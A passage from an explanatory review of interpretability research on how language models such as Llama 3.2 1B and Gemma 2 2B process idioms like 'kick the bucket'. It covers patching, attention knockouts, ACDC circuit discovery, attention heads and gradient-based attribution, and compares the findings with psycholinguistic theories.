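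### Two proposed routes

To test that, Oh and colleagues patched the hidden state at "because", one layer at a time. Every sentence has exactly one "because", so patching there also avoids having to match "kick the bucket" with "die".

Information from the idiom can reach the last word, "so", by two routes. In the intermediate route, "because" attends to the idiom and "so" attends to "because". In the direct route, "so" attends to the idiom itself. Overwriting the vector at "because" changes what the intermediate route carries, but the direct route still carries information from the idiom's original vectors.

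An idiom sentence and its two paraphrases allow four exchanges. The earlier version of the paper, which used 110 idioms that the model already read figuratively, covers all four and adds a control with a different idiom:

| Sentence that receives the vector | Source of the vector | Change in F | Change in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | Figurative paraphrase | up to +0.01 | 0 |
| Idiom | Literal paraphrase | about −0.09 | +0.22 |
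| Figurative paraphrase | Idiom | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Literal paraphrase | Idiom | +0.26 | −0.17 |
| Idiom | A different idiom | −0.09 | no significant change |

Replacing the vector at "because" in a literal sentence with the one from an idiom sentence raised F by 0.26 at layer 7. This is a large effect for one position, and it supports the claim that figurative information passes through this token.

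The evidence for a separate literal route is weaker. In the earlier version, it depended mainly on the first row of the table. Oh and colleagues reasoned that the figurative paraphrase replaces a mixed vector with a purely figurative one, so if L did not fall, the literal reading must reach the last word another way. But the patch hardly changed F either. The vectors from "die" and "kick the bucket" may have had similar effects, which is likely for idioms chosen because the model already read them figuratively. The intermediate route can also affect the literal reading, since L rose by 0.22 when the vector came from the literal paraphrase.

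The control with a different idiom is better evidence of a difference between the readings. It removes whatever "because" had taken from the original idiom, and only F fell. However, L was the smaller score in all these sentences, so it had less room to fall. The other idiom's figurative and literal words both became more likely, but the figurative words increased more. Oh and colleagues therefore describe the intermediate route as favouring the figurative reading rather than excluding the literal one.

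They also blocked attention directly, one layer at a time. When they stopped "because" from attending to the idiom in layer 5, F fell by 0.02 and L rose by 0.02. These changes are small, perhaps because a token that cannot attend to the idiom in one layer can do so in the next. L fell when they stopped the last token from attending to the idiom, which is the most direct support for a literal route that bypasses "because".

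For the same reason, patching does not completely isolate the direct route. If an experimenter overwrites "because" after layer 5, attention can copy information about the idiom into that position again in layer 6. Information can also pass through "he" and "was". With three positions between "bucket" and "so", it can take 2³ = 8 sequences of positions, and the two routes are only two of these. Blocking the connections across all layers, both individually and together, would show how much of F and L depends on each.

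F and L can also change in opposite directions without the routes competing, because probabilities must add up to 1. Showing competition would require evidence that one route weakens the other's contribution, for example that L rises by more than its proportional share when only the figurative route is blocked.

### The word, the position or the frame

In every sentence that Oh and colleagues tested, "because" comes directly after the idiom. The small variations in their sentence frame therefore do not separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. When they repeated the patching on other models, the two routes again favoured different readings, but those models were given the same frame, so the repetition does not separate these effects either.

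The position just after the idiom could matter because its token shows whether the phrase has ended. For example, "over" after "kick the bucket" would make the phrase literal. The model might therefore represent the figurative meaning at whichever token shows that the phrase has ended.

The token "because" could matter since it signals that a reason will follow. Predicting a reason requires information about what happened, so this token may gather the meaning of the preceding event. The words on both scoring lists are all reasons, so the score makes a token that helps the model predict a reason look more important.

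Inserting one word after the idiom would separate the two explanations:

| Sentence | Where the effect should peak if the word matters | Where it should peak if the position matters |
|---|---|---|
| He would kick the bucket because he was so | because | because |
| He would kick the bucket today because he was so | because | today |

The inserted word has to suit both readings and also appear in the paraphrases ("He would die today because he was so"). Testing several different insertions would help ensure that the result doesn't depend on "today". Replacing "because" with "since" would then show whether the effect is specific to "because" or occurs with any word that introduces a reason.

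Testing the frame requires an ending that does not introduce a reason, such as "He would kick the bucket and they would have to". The word "bury" fits the figurative reading and "refill" fits the literal one. The original procedure with two paraphrases could generate the full word lists. If patching "and" shifts these scores as much as patching "because" shifts the original scores, the intermediate route does not depend on causal sentences. If the effect disappears, the route may be part of how the model predicts reasons for events, whether or not the sentence contains an idiom.

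## Testing how context settles the reading

In ordinary text, the sentences before an idiom usually show which reading is meant. Oh and colleagues therefore put each idiom after two different contexts and repeated their knockouts. They also tested which layers carry information from the context to the idiom's tokens.

### One idiom after two contexts

"Kick the bucket" appears in two versions:

- **Figurative context:** "His breath rattled after every step. He would kick the bucket because he was so"
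- **Literal context:** "The vending machine ate his coins. He would kick the bucket because he was so"

The second sentence is the same in both, so any difference in the predicted next word comes from the context. Oh and colleagues describe their selection rule as keeping cases where the model gives more probability to the words that suit the context than to the alternative. The inequalities in their paper are weaker, since they only require F to be higher after the figurative context and L after the literal one. The model can meet both conditions and still prefer the figurative reading each time:

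| Idiom (all numbers invented) | F after figurative context | F after literal context | L after figurative context | L after literal context | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kick the bucket | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | yes |
| break the ice | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | yes |
| spill the beans | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 | no |

The rule removes idioms like the third, for which the context has no effect or the wrong one. The results therefore describe how the model uses context when the context has the right effect. Oh and colleagues do not report how many idioms passed.

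Part of the difference in F between the two contexts may also have nothing to do with "kick the bucket", because "sick" and "weak" suit a man whose breath rattles, whatever he does next. Both words would probably be likely even after "His breath rattled after every step. He would sit down because he was so", which contains no idiom. Running the same contexts with a neutral phrase such as "sit down" would measure that part of the difference, but Oh and colleagues report no such control.

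### How often models miss the context

Behavioural tests give a rough idea of how common the excluded cases are. *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) introduces a dataset of 402 English idioms in 2,066 sentences, half figurative and half literal. Each idiom has the same form in both uses, so a model cannot tell them apart by a change such as "the bucket was kicked". The models had to label each use as figurative or literal.

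Llama 3.1 405B labelled 88% of the sentences correctly and GPT-4o 84%. Under a stricter measure, which counts an idiom only if the model labels all its sentences correctly, the scores were 60% and 49%. This drop is no larger than independent errors would produce. There are about five sentences per idiom, and a model that gets each one right 88% of the time would get all five right only 53% of the time (0.88⁵). Mi and colleagues, however, take the drop as a sign that models rely on shallow cues.

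Llama 3 8B labelled all the figurative sentences correctly for 78% of idioms, but labelled all the literal ones correctly for only 49%. Llama 3.1 405B showed no such gap. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, which average 15 words, while the figurative ones came from existing datasets and average 28. Models could have used length or style as a clue, which would make the scores too high.

More recent models still lean towards figurative readings in some languages. Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, tested models in 18 languages and dialects, none of them English. The models chose between the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and two wrong answers. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 was right for 97% of figurative uses but only 35% of literal ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro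 was right for 99% and 40%. On a sample of the Russian questions, native speakers scored 99% and the better of these two models scored 65%.

Some of the errors may come from the questions, because Almheiri and colleagues wrote the answer options for dialogues and reused them for single sentences, where the literal option did not always fit. But when they asked about idioms without any context and offered only the two meanings, GPT-5.2 chose the figurative meaning 55 percentage points more often than the literal one. A model with such a strong default needs clear evidence from the context to choose the literal meaning.

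It is less clear whether common idioms are especially prone to this error. Mi and colleagues found that models tended to recognise literal uses better, and figurative uses worse, for more frequent expressions. *IdiomX A Multilingual Benchmark for Idiom Understanding, Retrieval, and Interpretation* (2026) reports the opposite problem for a RoBERTa classifier, which sometimes labelled frequent idioms as figurative in literal contexts.

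Neither test included Llama 3.2 1B, and labelling a sentence is a different task from predicting its next word. Still, judging by the results for larger models, the selection probably removed many idioms, or kept many for which the literal context had only a weak effect.

### Knockouts after each context

With context added, the largest average effects of the layer knockouts were:

| Layers knocked out | Context | Lowest ΔF | Highest ΔL |
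|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | figurative | −0.62 | +0.66 |
| MLP | literal | −0.33 | +0.09 |
| Attention | figurative | −0.33 | +0.48 |
| Attention | literal | −0.32 | +0.16 |

All these effects come from layers 0 to 3, although the two figures in the same row may come from different layers. Oh and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve the figurative reading even after a literal context, but that the context already weakens the retrieval there.

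The evidence for retrieval is good. After a literal context, knocking out MLP layer 1 still lowers F by 0.33. F cannot fall below zero, so the figurative words must have held at least 0.33 of the probability on average before the knockout, even though the context favoured the literal reading and the selection had removed the idioms for which the context failed.

The evidence that context weakens retrieval in these layers is less certain. After a literal context, F presumably starts lower and L higher, so F has less room to fall and L has less room to rise. For example, a knockout that halved F after both contexts might reduce it from 0.80 to 0.40 after the other context but from 0.40 to 0.20 after the literal one (invented values), which would make the effect look weaker after the literal context. In the attention layers, F falls by almost the same amount after both contexts, so only the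 smaller rise in L suggests that the literal context made a difference.

The rise in L after a figurative context is also surprisingly large. L must have averaged at least 0.66 after the MLP knockout, although the sentence about rattling breath was still there and the final "so" could attend to it. If the knockout had removed only the idiom's figurative meaning, the context should still have favoured "sick" over "angry". The replacement value may explain part of the rise. Oh and colleagues do not say whether they averaged over sentences with one kind of context or both, and an average that included literal contexts would add some of their content to the figurative run.

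After a literal context, the effect reverses in attention layers 3 to 7, where a knockout raises F and lowers L. Limited room for change cannot explain this reversal. These layers must normally help the literal reading, probably by bringing information from the context to the idiom. Without context, knocking out attention after layer 4 had almost no effect, which supports this explanation. Oh and colleagues describe two stages, in which early layers retrieve the figurative reading and middle layers correct it if it doesn't fit the context. They report a similar pattern in the other three models, but only as charts.

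### Swapping the context that the idiom attends to

A knockout of an attention layer removes everything the layer adds at the idiom span, including what one word of the idiom passes to another. To test the use of context more directly, Oh and colleagues changed what the idiom's tokens could read while keeping their queries, which determine what they look for. Going from the figurative to the literal context, the procedure is:

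1. Run the model on the version with the vending machine and save the keys and values in one attention layer.
2. Run the model on the version with the rattling breath. In the same layer, keep the queries at "kick", "the" and "bucket", but match them with the saved keys and add up the saved values.
3. Let the rest of the model run, and measure the changes in F and L.
4. Repeat this for every layer, then exchange the two versions.

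The attention output at idiom position i, before the output matrix, becomes:

output(i) = Σⱼ softmax(qᵢ(figurative) · kⱼ(literal) / √d) vⱼ(literal)

In an invented example with d = 1, the query at "bucket" is 2. This position can attend to one context word and to "bucket" itself, whose key and value are 0 in both runs. A positive output favours the idiomatic reading, dying, and a negative output favours the literal one, kicking a pail.

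| Source of keys and values | Key of the context word | Its value | Its attention weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative run ("rattled") | 1 | +1 | 0.88 | +0.88 |
| Literal run ("machine") | 0.5 | −1 | 0.73 | −0.73 |

The query is the same in both rows, so the change comes entirely from the keys and values. Exchanging them together does not show which matters more. The new key reduces attention to the context word, while the new value reverses that word's effect.

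If the model's prediction changes after such a swap, the keys and values in that layer carry information about the context, and the model uses what the idiom's tokens read from them. The tokens may not have read it directly from the context sentence, because by layer 3 the vectors at "He", "would" and the idiom itself may already contain information about the vending machine, and their keys and values also come from the other run. Layer 0 is an exception because each of its keys and values is computed from the vector of a single token. "Kick" has the same vector there in both runs, so an effect in layer 0 must come from the words of the context or from a difference in token positions between the runs.

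When the original run had a figurative context, the swap had an effect in layer 0, with further peaks in layers 2 to 3 and 6. When the original run had a literal context, the swap lowered the literal score and raised the figurative score across layers 2 to 6. Oh and colleagues infer that the model uses the context at the idiom's tokens mainly in layers 2 to 6, after layers 0 and 1 have retrieved the figurative reading. They infer that layer 0 is also important when the context is figurative.

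The effect in layer 0 may not involve the idiom's meaning. An attention head could copy "breath" and "rattled" to the position of "bucket", and later tokens could pick up a general association with illness from there. The neutral phrase "sit down" would also be a useful control here. If swapping the keys and values at "sit down" changed F just as much, the test would have found a general use of context rather than a way of choosing between readings.

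Oh and colleagues also applied the logit lens, which turns hidden states into word predictions, separately to the outputs of the attention and MLP layers at the idiom's last token. The attention outputs began to favour different words after the two contexts at around layer 8, and the MLP outputs at layer 10. These layers are later than those where interventions had an effect, so they do not mark where the model first uses the context. The logit lens can miss earlier use because it detects only information that already points towards particular output words. It was also applied at "bucket", where the next word is "because", while "sick" and "angry" become plausible only after "so".

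### Three accounts of how people understand idioms

Psychologists disagree about when people arrive at the figurative meaning. Literal-first accounts hold that people try the literal meaning and look for another only if it does not fit. Samuel Bobrow and Susan Bell's 1973 proposal usually counts as literal-first, but Santos, Carvalho and Rennó-Costa (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Effort in L2 Idiomatic Processing*, summarise it as a separate way of processing idioms in which people retrieve the phrase from a mental list, like a long word.

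Gibbs (1980), in *Spilling the beans on understanding and memory for idioms in conversation*, argued that people can access the figurative meaning directly. In the first experiment, students read stories that ended with a sentence such as "He's singing a different tune", then judged a paraphrase of it. They took 3.4 seconds to read the sentence and judge the paraphrase when the story supported the figurative meaning, and 4.3 seconds when it supported the literal one. Without a story, the students wrongly rejected 51% of literal paraphrases but only 15% of figurative ones.

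Gibbs proposed that people do a "double-take" on literal uses, considering the familiar figurative meaning before rejecting it. Longer times alone don't establish this, because unusual uses could just be harder to understand. But in a memory test the next day, people prompted with the figurative meaning, such as "reveal secret", recalled literal uses (57%) about as often as figurative ones (54%). This suggests that they had considered the figurative meaning in both cases, although the prompt could also have reminded them of the well-known phrase during the test.

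In a rival account, both meanings develop in parallel. Swinney and Cutler (1979), in *The access and processing of idiomatic expressions*, found that people recognised idioms as acceptable phrases faster than matched control phrases. They concluded that people store idioms as single items and start retrieving them at the first word, while also working out the literal meaning.

Cacciari and Tabossi (1988), in *The comprehension of idioms*, found that when an idiom's figurative meaning becomes active depends on how early a listener can recognise the idiom. Participants heard a sentence containing an idiom, then decided whether letters on a screen formed a word. A faster response suggests that a related meaning is already active. For predictable idioms, people responded faster to words related to the figurative meaning as soon as the idiom ended. For idioms they could not recognise until the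 last word, they responded faster to words related to that word's literal meaning. After 300 milliseconds, they responded faster to both kinds of word. Cacciari and Tabossi proposed that the figurative meaning belongs to a configuration of ordinary words, which people recognise once they have heard enough of it.

Context can make an idiom's figurative meaning available sooner without suppressing the literal meaning of its last word. In *Context Effects in the Comprehension of Idioms*, Tabossi and Cacciari (1988) presented 11 of the less predictable idioms after contexts that favoured the figurative meaning. At the end of the idiom, people responded faster to words related to the figurative meaning (622 milliseconds) and to the last word's literal meaning (616) than to unrelated words (665).

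In *The multidetermined nature of idiom processing*, Libben and Titone (2008) found that familiarity helped comprehension in all their experiments, while decomposability helped only in tasks that required an explicit judgement about meaning. They concluded that several kinds of information contribute to the figurative meaning as each becomes available.

The findings for Llama most resemble Gibbs's double-take, since early layers support the figurative reading even after a literal context and later layers work against it. But they also fit a parallel account, because both readings remain available, and a configuration account, because the model has to combine several words. Testing predictable and unpredictable idioms separately would help to distinguish these accounts. If the model recognises configurations, patching should reveal a figurative meaning before the last word of a predictable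 idiom, but only at the last word of an unpredictable one.

### Why layers are not moments in time

Layer 5 cannot change what layer 1 has already computed at "bucket". If layer 1 supplies the figurative meaning and layer 5 brings in the context, correcting that meaning depends on layer 5.

The order of words is separate from the order of layers. Llama 3.2 1B runs all 16 layers at every token, whether or not the context helps, so a literal use does not take it longer, as it did Gibbs's students. Even when the model processes one word at a time, only layers 11 and later at "bucket" can use what layer 10 computed at "kick".

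This suggests that literal contexts may take effect late because the model needs several layers to combine "vending machine", "ate" and "coins" into a reason for anger. That meaning could then reach the idiom's tokens only in the middle layers, even without an earlier figurative reading. A prompt that states the anger in one word, such as "Furious, he would kick the bucket because he was so", would test this. If the literal information then takes effect in earlier layers, the delay comes from interpreting the context and not from revising the reading of the idiom.

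There is some evidence that layers correspond to stages of human reading. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, used hidden states to predict eye movements in five languages. Early layers were better than surprisal (the negative logarithm of a word's probability) at predicting early measures, such as the length of the first fixation on a word. Surprisal was better at predicting total reading time. According to *As easy as cake or a piece of pie*, early measures in idiom research reflect recognition of a known phrase, and later ones reflect making sense of it. But Tsipidi and colleagues studied reading in general, so their results do not show that layer 5 corresponds to a later moment than layer 1 in understanding an idiom.

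*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) offers a measure that researchers could apply to idioms. It calculates surprisal after every layer and finds the average depth at which it changes:

D = Σ (depth × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

A word has a high D when its surprisal changes mostly in late layers, and D predicts how long people spend on the word. For idioms, researchers could measure D at the word that reveals which meaning is intended, such as "sick" or "angry", and compare it with people's reading times for the same sentences. If literal contexts increased both, and the idioms with the largest increase in D also slowed people down most, that would strengthen the case for comparing the model's layers with the double-take.

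## Building a circuit connection by connection

Knockouts and patching show which positions, layers and heads matter for processing an idiom, but not how those parts connect. Gomes used an adapted version of ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) to look for the connections. ACDC removes a model's connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal makes a noticeable difference.

### The ACDC algorithm

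*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC to automate a search that researchers had been doing by hand. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose prompts that show the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save the output of every component.
3. Start with the complete graph and go through its components from the output back to the input.
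4. At each component, remove one incoming connection by replacing what it carries with the saved value.
5. Compare the predictions of the reduced graph H with those of the full model G. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when both give every word v the same probability: D(G, H) = Σ p_G(v) log(p_G(v) / p_H(v)).
6. If the removal raises D by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise, restore the connection.
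7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for the component's other connections, then move to the next component.

One test used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier manual work had found. However, the results depended heavily on the threshold, the metric and the corrupted prompts. For one task, they also depended on the order in which ACDC tested a component's connections. The algorithm tended to miss components that make the right answer less likely, even though these also contribute to the model's behaviour.

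### Changes for idioms

Gomes made five changes to the search:

- **Separate positions.** Every head has its own node at each token, so the search can keep a head at "cake" and remove the same head at "of".
- **Separate queries, keys and values.** The search can replace each of these on its own, which separates effects on where a head reads from effects on what it copies.
- **Only exchange between tokens.** The search never replaces the output of an MLP layer, or a head's attention to its own position.
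- **A score in the middle of the model.** The search measures the cosine similarity to the meaning sentence ("That was easy") at layer 4 or 5, and d is the amount by which a removal lowers it.
- **Harmful components stay.** The search keeps a connection if d is above τ or below −τ, so the circuit includes connections that work against the figurative meaning.

Short sentences and an early stopping point make this feasible. When "slice" replaces "piece", only the vectors at "piece", "of" and "cake" can differ between the two runs. Each head then has three outputs, three queries, three keys and three values that could matter, so the 40 heads in layers 0 to 4 have at most 480 connections.

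The example below shows three steps of such a search with τ = 0.005. Heads A and B both copy information about "piece" to "cake", while head C copies information about "was".

| Connection tested (all numbers invented) | Score before | Score after removal | Drop d | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to "cake" | 0.600 | 0.598 | 0.002 | remove |
| B to "cake" | 0.598 | 0.595 | 0.003 | remove |
| A to "cake" | 0.595 | 0.460 | 0.135 | keep |

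The finished circuit contains head A but not head B. If the search had tested A first, it would have kept B instead. The model may therefore still use a head that is missing from the circuit.

The threshold also limits how much each removal can lower the score, but not how much the removals lower it in total. Thirty removals that each lower the score by just under 0.005 would together lower it by almost 0.15, which is about the whole difference in score between "a piece of cake" and its corrupted versions.

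Gomes chose a threshold for each swap by running the search with many values of τ. If τ is very low, the number of connections rises exponentially, because the search keeps connections with tiny effects that probably have little to do with idioms. A sudden fall in the number as τ increases suggests that the search has dropped an important component. The best threshold lies between these points, and the paper says it is generally 0.004 to 0.008. Seven of the 32 thresholds fall outside that range. The lowest is 0.003, for "skipped the boat", and the highest is 0.010, for "punched the bucket". Because the thresholds differ, circuit sizes are not directly comparable between idioms.

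Finally, Gomes merged the circuits from an idiom's four swaps, keeping every connection that appeared in any of them and giving it its largest effect across the swaps. Gomes then removed heads with no incoming connections and heads with only a query connection, since these either process a single token or read words before the idiom.

### The circuit for "a piece of cake"

In the merged circuit for this idiom, head 5 in layer 1, which Gomes writes as (1,5), has by far the largest effect. Removing it lowers the similarity to "That was easy" by 0.15, about as much as corrupting the idiom does. Heads (2,1) and (2,4) each have an effect of 0.02. All the attention nodes are at "cake" except one, which is at "of".

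The heads exchange information between tokens only in layers 0 to 2, but layer 3 is the first layer where the idiom is clearly more similar to "That was easy" than the corrupted sentences are. Gomes infers that heads first bring the information to the last token and later layers then turn it into a figurative meaning. The residual stream has room to hold the information in between because it has 2,304 dimensions and each head writes to only 256 of them.

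Removing the heads' connections lowers the score, which is causal evidence for the first phase. The search never replaced any MLP outputs, so the evidence for the second phase is only the timing of the rise in similarity. Patching the MLP outputs at "cake" in layers 3 and 4 would test whether those layers produce the figurative meaning.

### Heads that recur across eight idioms

Gomes calls heads that have large effects for several idioms "Idiom Heads". The clearest case is (2,0), followed by (1,2), (1,3) and (1,5). The table shows how much removing each of them lowers the similarity, leaving out effects smaller than 0.01:

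| Idiom | (1,2) | (1,3) | (1,5) | (2,0) | Largest effect of any other head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kicked the bucket | – | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| a piece of cake | – | – | 0.15 | – | 0.02 |
| hit the sack | – | 0.02 | – | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| rocket science | 0.03 | – | 0.02 | – | 0.01 |
| missed the boat | 0.03 | – | – | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| pulling your leg | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.11 | 0.02 |
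| under the weather | 0.16 | – | – | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| faced the music | – | 0.09 | – | 0.09 | 0.03 |

No head in layers 3 or 4 has an effect above 0.03, so information moves between tokens mainly in layers 0 to 2. For all eight idioms, the figurative meaning becomes distinct by layer 4 or 5. But the method is somewhat biased towards early heads, because the score is measured at layer 4 or 5. A head in layer 4 has at most two MLP layers after it that could turn what it copies into a figurative meaning before the score is measured.

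The effects for "rocket science" are all small, so the search barely localized that idiom. Its imperfect swaps may be why.

Nearly all the processing also happens at the idiom's last token. The head at "of" is the only exception across the eight idioms. Gomes argues that it would waste resources to prepare the idiom at "piece of" when the next word may not be "cake". This is plausible, but the score uses only the vector at the last token, so information at "of" can affect the score only if attention moves it to "cake". The sentences also end with the idiom, so the search could not have found processing at later words such as "because", where Oh and colleagues found figurative information in Llama.

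Most idioms involve several heads, which Gomes interprets as redundancy that keeps the model robust when another task needs one of them. The effects do not fit this interpretation well. If two heads were interchangeable, the search would remove the first one it tested and keep the second, as in the invented example. The circuit for "kicked the bucket" has six heads with effects between 0.05 and 0.20, which suggests that the model depends on several of them together. However, the merged circuit may combine heads from different swaps, so distinguishing the two interpretations would require separate results for each swap.

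### A word pattern behind head (2,0)

Head (2,0) matters for six of the eight idioms, all of which have a verb or preposition followed by "the" or "your" and then a noun. The other two, "a piece of cake" and "rocket science", lack this form. If the head's involvement were unrelated to the form, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 28, since there are 28 ways to choose two idioms from eight.

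Distance alone does not explain the result, because (2,0) has no listed effect for "a piece of cake", even though "piece" is two tokens before "cake", just as "kicked" is two tokens before "bucket". A better explanation may be that the head has a general grammatical function, such as connecting a noun to the verb or preposition that governs it. If so, it would also be active in "kicked the ball" and "under the table".

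There is some evidence that the head responds to particular words. For five of the six idioms, its query connection appears in the circuit, so replacing the noun changes where the head reads. The exception is "kicked the bucket", where "buckets" and "pail" work almost as well as "bucket". But a head that connects verbs to their objects could also depend on how often the two words occur together. Gomes interprets two other heads in the "kicked the bucket" circuit, (0,0) and (2,6), as detecting "the" before a noun. That circuit came from a separate search that also replaced "the".

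Testing idioms with other patterns would help show whether (2,0) is a general idiom head. If it is, it should also matter for phrases such as "by and large" and "once in a blue moon".

### Is there a general idiom direction?

A head could serve many idioms by detecting a property that all idiomatic words share. In that case, the queries of idiomatic nouns and the keys of idiomatic verbs would all have a large component in a common direction. To test this, Gomes computed the products of queries and keys in head (2,0) for four idioms in the frame "He ___ the ___":

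| Query at | kicked | hit | missed | faced | Average for two replacements of the idiom's own verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | **72** | 50 | 10 | 22 | 28 |
| sack | 14 | **81** | 25 | 44 | 34 |
| boat | 18 | 6 | **70** | 8 | 29 |
| music | 8 | 40 | 0 | **81** | 27 |

The products for true idioms, in bold, are between 70 and 81. The other combinations reach at most 50 and average about 20. Gomes points out that attention depends exponentially on these products and concludes that each idiom has its own direction rather than sharing a universal one.

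The size of the difference in attention depends on whether these products already include the usual division by √d, which the paper does not specify. √d is 16 for the 256-dimensional heads of Gemma 2 2B. If the table shows the products before this division, the difference between "kicked" (72) and "hit" (50) becomes 22/16, or about 1.4. All else being equal, the odds that "bucket" attends to the verb are then about four times (e^1.4) as high for "kicked" as for "hit", which is a clear but far from absolute preference. If the products already include the division, the odds differ by a factor of hundreds or more.

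With either scale, a weaker common direction remains possible. Suppose that each idiomatic noun's query has a component a in the common direction and each idiomatic verb's key has a component b. Every product in the table then contains the same amount:

q · k = ab + (the part specific to the two words)

If the specific parts average zero for mismatched words, ab is about 20 before scaling, roughly a quarter of the average of 76 for true idioms. After scaling, even this would multiply the odds of attending to the verb by about 3.6. Testing whether the 20 is related to idioms would require the products for ordinary verbs, such as "painted" with "bucket". If those also average 20, there is no sign of a common idiom component. If they average −20, the component could be as large as 40.

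The last column somewhat supports Gomes. Replacement verbs such as "booted" and "punched" do not complete the idiom, yet they average about 30, more than the verbs of other idioms do. Similarity to the right verb therefore seems to matter more than belonging to some idiom. There are three exceptions, and the clearest is "hit" with "bucket" (50, compared with 28 for the replacements).

The table is good evidence that a shared direction does not account for most of this head's effect on these four idioms. It does not cover other heads, idioms with other word patterns or the residual stream.

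### Augmented reception

Gomes also found that processing in early layers changes where later heads attend, and calls this "augmented reception". Replacing "piece" with "chunk" in "piece of cake" doesn't change the word vector for "cake", so every head in layer 0 has the same query at "cake" in both sentences. But by layer 2, the query of head (2,1) at "cake" differs enough for the search to keep that connection. Earlier heads must have brought information about "piece" to "cake", which changed how head (2,1) distributed its attention.

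Small words can have the same effect. When Gomes replaced "the" in "kicked the bucket" with "a", the query connection of head (2,0) at "bucket" appeared in the circuit. With "this", the query connection of head (1,5) appeared. Both heads attend strongly to "kicked", so "the" influences attention from "bucket" to the verb even though neither head needs to copy anything from "the".

The search replaces queries separately from keys and values, so this is causal evidence that the queries matter. It is weaker evidence of a mechanism for idioms, because any query after layer 0 can depend on earlier words, and Elhage and colleagues had already described how one head's output can shape the query of a later one. The effect of (2,1) for "a piece of cake" is also only 0.02. Gomes suggests that augmented reception saves resources, because a head that attends less to "slice" in "a slice of cake" can attend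 more to other words. Testing this would require measuring where the attention goes instead and comparing it with literal phrases.

### Limits of the idiom circuits

Gomes acknowledges that choosing the thresholds involves judgement and suggests measuring the size of effects unrelated to idioms. One way would be to run the same search on literal pairs, such as "a piece of bread" and "a slice of bread". The threshold could then be set above most of the effects in the literal phrases.

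The circuits come from one model and one sentence per idiom. The paper says its findings do not appear to depend on the architecture, but it reports no results for other models. Oh and colleagues also found most of their idiomatic heads in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B, so the two studies agree on the approximate depth. The studies used different scores and interventions, so this agreement does not show that the heads in the two models do the same thing.

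The pruned circuits are easier to read than the merged ones, but Gomes says they will not in general reproduce the full model's result faithfully. The paper also gives no faithfulness score for the merged circuits. Because the search leaves every MLP layer in place, even a good score would not show that a small part of the model is enough to interpret the idiom.

### Estimating effects with gradients

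ACDC needs a separate run for every connection it tests. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections even without separate positions, so a search over hundreds of longer sentences takes a great deal of computation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed estimating all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (e_corrupted − e_original) · gradient of the score with respect to e

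Here e is what a connection carries, and the gradient is the rate at which the score changes for small changes in e. The method, called edge attribution patching, needs one run on each sentence and one backward pass to compute the gradients for every connection. Researchers then keep the connections with the largest estimates.

The estimates are rough. In a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of real patching, and Syed and colleagues found that they tended to overstate those effects. Even so, the method recovered known circuits better than ACDC in two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend using it first to discard most connections, then running ACDC on the rest.

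Estimates can also be too low when a component's response has levelled off. Suppose a component responds to an input z with min(z, 1), and z is 2 in the idiom sentence and 0 in the corrupted one (invented values). Changing z from 2 to 0 lowers the response from 1 to 0, but the gradient at z = 2 is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed this problem by averaging the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the original one. The method is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). With five steps, the inputs in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.4, so the estimated effect is (0 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true value of −1.

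On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits that were at least as faithful as those from the simpler method, although real patching sometimes did better than both. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit can share most of its components with a known circuit and still be less faithful.

EAP-IG also works with the KL divergence, whose gradient is zero before anything has changed. This advantage matters less for the similarity score that Gomes used, because an idiom with a similarity of 0.6 is not at a maximum, where the gradient would be zero. A greater concern for idioms is that EAP-IG averages gradients over blends of two word vectors. A blend of "piece" and "slice" is not a word, and as it shifts from one to the other, the model may process it as the idiom at first and then switch abruptly. Five steps could miss the switch, so the strongest connections would still need to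 be tested by actual patching.

Neither paper tests idioms. Their tasks include completing names and years, matching verbs to subjects and naming the category that diamonds belong to.

### Combining idioms of different lengths

Gomes ran a separate search for each idiom and then compared the heads. Haklay and colleagues' position-aware discovery method could instead search for one circuit across many idioms while still distinguishing the words within each idiom. It extends edge attribution patching to the query, key and value connections between positions.

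Most automatic methods add up a connection's effects over all positions, which can hide important connections. If a head has an effect of +0.10 at "bucket" and −0.09 at "because" (invented values), the sum is only 0.01. When Haklay and colleagues ranked connections in GPT-2 small with and without such cancellation, 17% of the top 1% changed, compared with 4% between different samples of the data. Summing can also rank a connection with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position. In the task with years, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had far fewer connections.

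For idioms, the roles could be "verb", "determiner" and "last noun". "Kick the bucket" and "bite the bullet" fit these roles, and a noun split into two tokens would still fill one role. But every example must have the same roles in the same order, so "rocket science" and "under the weather" would need different roles, or broader ones such as "first content word" and "last content word". With broader roles, researchers could test whether (2,0) also matters outside its usual word pattern.

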